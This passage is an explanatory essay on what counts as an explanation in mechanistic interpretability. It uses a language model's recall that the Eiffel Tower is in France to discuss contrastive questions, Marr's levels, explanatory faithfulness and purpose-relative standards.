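Which details matter depends on the question. Siegel and Craver use the example of a balloon that pops when someone heats it with a hair dryer. The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, so it helps explain why the balloon popped. But it doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact in mathematical form.

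The claim that middle MLP layers look up the countries of landmarks helps explain why a model asked where the Eiffel Tower is stops answering "France" when an experimenter disables those layers. It doesn't explain how the layers get from the Eiffel Tower to France. One researcher can therefore treat the claim as an explanation, while another treats it as a description of what still needs to be explained.

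Some philosophers make the question more precise by stating a contrast. Instead of asking why the model answers "France", one can ask why it answers "France" and not something else. Different alternatives call for different explanations:

- **Why "France" and not "Paris"?** The answer lies in how the word "country" affects the later layers. Researchers can describe this fairly well, though they disagree about how selective the attention heads are.
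- **Why "France" and not "Germany", as for the Brandenburg Gate?** The two prompts name different landmarks. Activation patching can find the vectors that carry this difference, without showing how the model turns each landmark into its country.
- **Why "France" and not "Italy", as if the model had learned that the tower is in Rome?** Here the prompt is the same and the weights differ. An answer would have to identify what in the weights makes the difference.

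The third contrast matters most for the weight-derivation standard. ROME gives a partial answer because it finds a change to the weights that makes the model place the tower in Rome. But many other changes could have the same effect, and a model trained on text that placed the tower in Rome might not differ from the original in the same way as the edited model.

### Applying these ideas to neural networks

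In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue that many interpretability researchers treat finding a component as a full explanation. They might find a neuron that affects the answer without explaining what the neuron does, or find a circuit without dividing its work into steps.

Some researchers think editing and tracing may have given conflicting results because the MLP layers were assigned the wrong role before anyone had set out the steps of recall. They compare this to research on speech, where neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved but understood the parts better once they had proposed specific computational steps.

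This diagnosis is plausible but hard to confirm. The three-step account now supplies the steps, but it attributes enrichment to a wide range of MLP layers and doesn't predict which layer to edit to change a fact about the Eiffel Tower. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override the others, which could also explain the mismatch.

Vilas and colleagues recommend organizing explanations by David Marr's levels of analysis. The computational level describes what a system does and why. The algorithmic level describes the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level describes how physical parts carry out those steps. In the Eiffel Tower example, the computational level would be completing the sentence with the right country, the algorithmic level would be the steps of recall, and the implementation level would be the matrix multiplications on a computer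 chip.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers already know essentially everything about the implementation of a neural network, because they can read every weight and repeat any run exactly. To meet the weight-derivation standard, researchers therefore need an argument that connects the implementation to the answer in a way people can follow, not more information about the implementation.

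Vilas and colleagues accept that an explanation can be complete at one level of abstraction even if it leaves out details at others. An account of recall in terms of attention heads and MLP layers does not have to mention individual neurons. But they want researchers to justify the level they choose, and complain that many just copy it from earlier studies.

They also doubt that a complete low-level map leads naturally to an explanation. Neuroscientists once hoped that detailed maps of the brain's connections would show how it produces cognitive abilities, but critics say these projects promised too much. One reason is that brain circuits rarely correspond one to one with the steps of an algorithm. The athlete study ran into a similar difficulty in a language model, even though the researchers had every weight from the start.

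### Matching the model's internal steps

An account can reproduce a model's answers without describing how the model gets them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires matching outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires matching internal steps. If an explanation predicts the activations sᵢ at layer i and the model's real activations are xᵢ, then it is explanatorily faithful to the extent that

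sᵢ ≈ xᵢ for every layer i

across the relevant inputs. A table that pairs landmarks with countries could be behaviourally faithful, but it would predict no activations and so could not be explanatorily faithful.

By this definition, the three-step account falls short too. It describes the vector at "Tower" gaining attributes over several layers, but doesn't specify what the vector should be after layer 5 or layer 10. The account would do better under a looser definition that compared only the main stages, but that comparison wouldn't test what happens within the lookup.

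Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability depends on a conjecture they call explanatory optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms neural networks learn in order to generalize. The conjecture has little bearing on arbitrary facts because, as they acknowledge, a model may have memorized some answers, in which case its internal structure may not explain any interesting generalization. Someone could accept the conjecture and still doubt that the link between the Eiffel Tower and France has an explanation people can understand.

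In *Evaluating Explanations*, they propose criteria for choosing between explanations, including accuracy, simplicity, and success on observations that the explanation was not designed to fit. Another criterion is that an explanation should be hard to vary, which they measure with

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E assigns to the observed data, and k(E) measures the explanation's complexity, such as its length in bits. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase hv.

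Under this formula, it is difficult for an explanation of a single arbitrary fact to gain more in accuracy than it adds in length. Suppose an explanation covers how a model recalls countries in general but treats 200 countries as equally likely for each landmark. Adding "Eiffel Tower: France" improves its accuracy on one prompt by about 7.6 bits. But the addition takes at least that many bits to specify the country, and additional bits to specify the landmark, so it lowers the total score. If the explanation has to predict the answers to ten prompts about the tower and treats them separately, the same addition improves accuracy by about 76 bits and probably raises the total score.

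However, the addition only describes the model's outputs, so a good score doesn't make it a mechanistic explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* separately requires an explanation to refer to real parts of the model and to give a continuous chain of causes.

### Should the purpose set the standard?

If the relevant details depend on the question, perhaps the standard for an explanation should depend on what someone wants to do with it. Editing a fact, predicting answers to new prompts and guaranteeing that a fact is absent have very different requirements.

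Someone who wants to correct one answer may not need to know where the model stores the original fact, since edits can work in layers that tracing doesn't highlight. But if the correction should also change related answers, such as the tower's country, it could help to know which parts of the model use the fact.

We can usually find out what a model will do on a new prompt by running it, so an explanation is more useful when there are too many prompts to try. Knowing the steps of recall lets us predict, for example, that a model may fail to reverse a fact, but not whether it will recognize an unusual name for the tower, because that depends on the lookup.

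Guaranteeing absence is the hardest of the three. A developer may need to show that a model no longer contains someone's private address. One successful prompt proves that the model can produce the address, but however many prompts fail, another might still work. Jang and colleagues' model, for example, had stored capitals that it never gave in response to one type of prompt. Because of the alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found, a model might also still produce the address after a developer disables only the path it normally uses.

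Even a derivation of why the model gives an answer would not provide this guarantee, because the developer needs to show that no prompt leads to that answer. The developer also has to decide when a fact counts as absent. A language model might infer a deleted fact from others it still stores, just as the two-weight memory described earlier still answered "France" without the Eiffel Tower's own contribution.

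A related disagreement about research strategy became prominent in 2025. Supporters of "pragmatic" interpretability, including Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wanted to focus on concrete problems and judge methods by whether they help solve them. Supporters of "ambitious" interpretability still aimed for a thorough understanding of how networks work. The two sides could agree on every verdict in the table above and still disagree about whether closing the remaining gap is worth the effort.

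The main objection to letting the purpose set the standard is that an explanation can be useful for a purpose without being true. Ptolemy's model predicted where the planets would appear in the sky, but its circles do not explain why planets move. *Evaluating Explanations* mentions two studies of the same algorithmic task that proposed mechanisms that seemed valid but contradicted each other. Both mechanisms might be useful for some purpose, but they can't both be right about the same model.

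Craver offers a way to reconcile these points. In his view, context determines what needs explaining and how much detail is enough, but whether a particular detail is relevant to that question is objective. He also argues that explanations are valuable partly because they are useful. A model that describes the real mechanism can be used to predict what would happen under a wider range of conditions than one that only summarizes past behaviour.

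On this view, usefulness is evidence that an explanation is true, and stronger evidence when the explanation keeps working in new conditions. *Evaluating Explanations* similarly treats practical usefulness as one sign of truth among several. A developer who only wants the model to output "Rome" can reasonably stop once an edit achieves this, but the edit's success doesn't make it true that the model had stored "Paris" in the edited layer.
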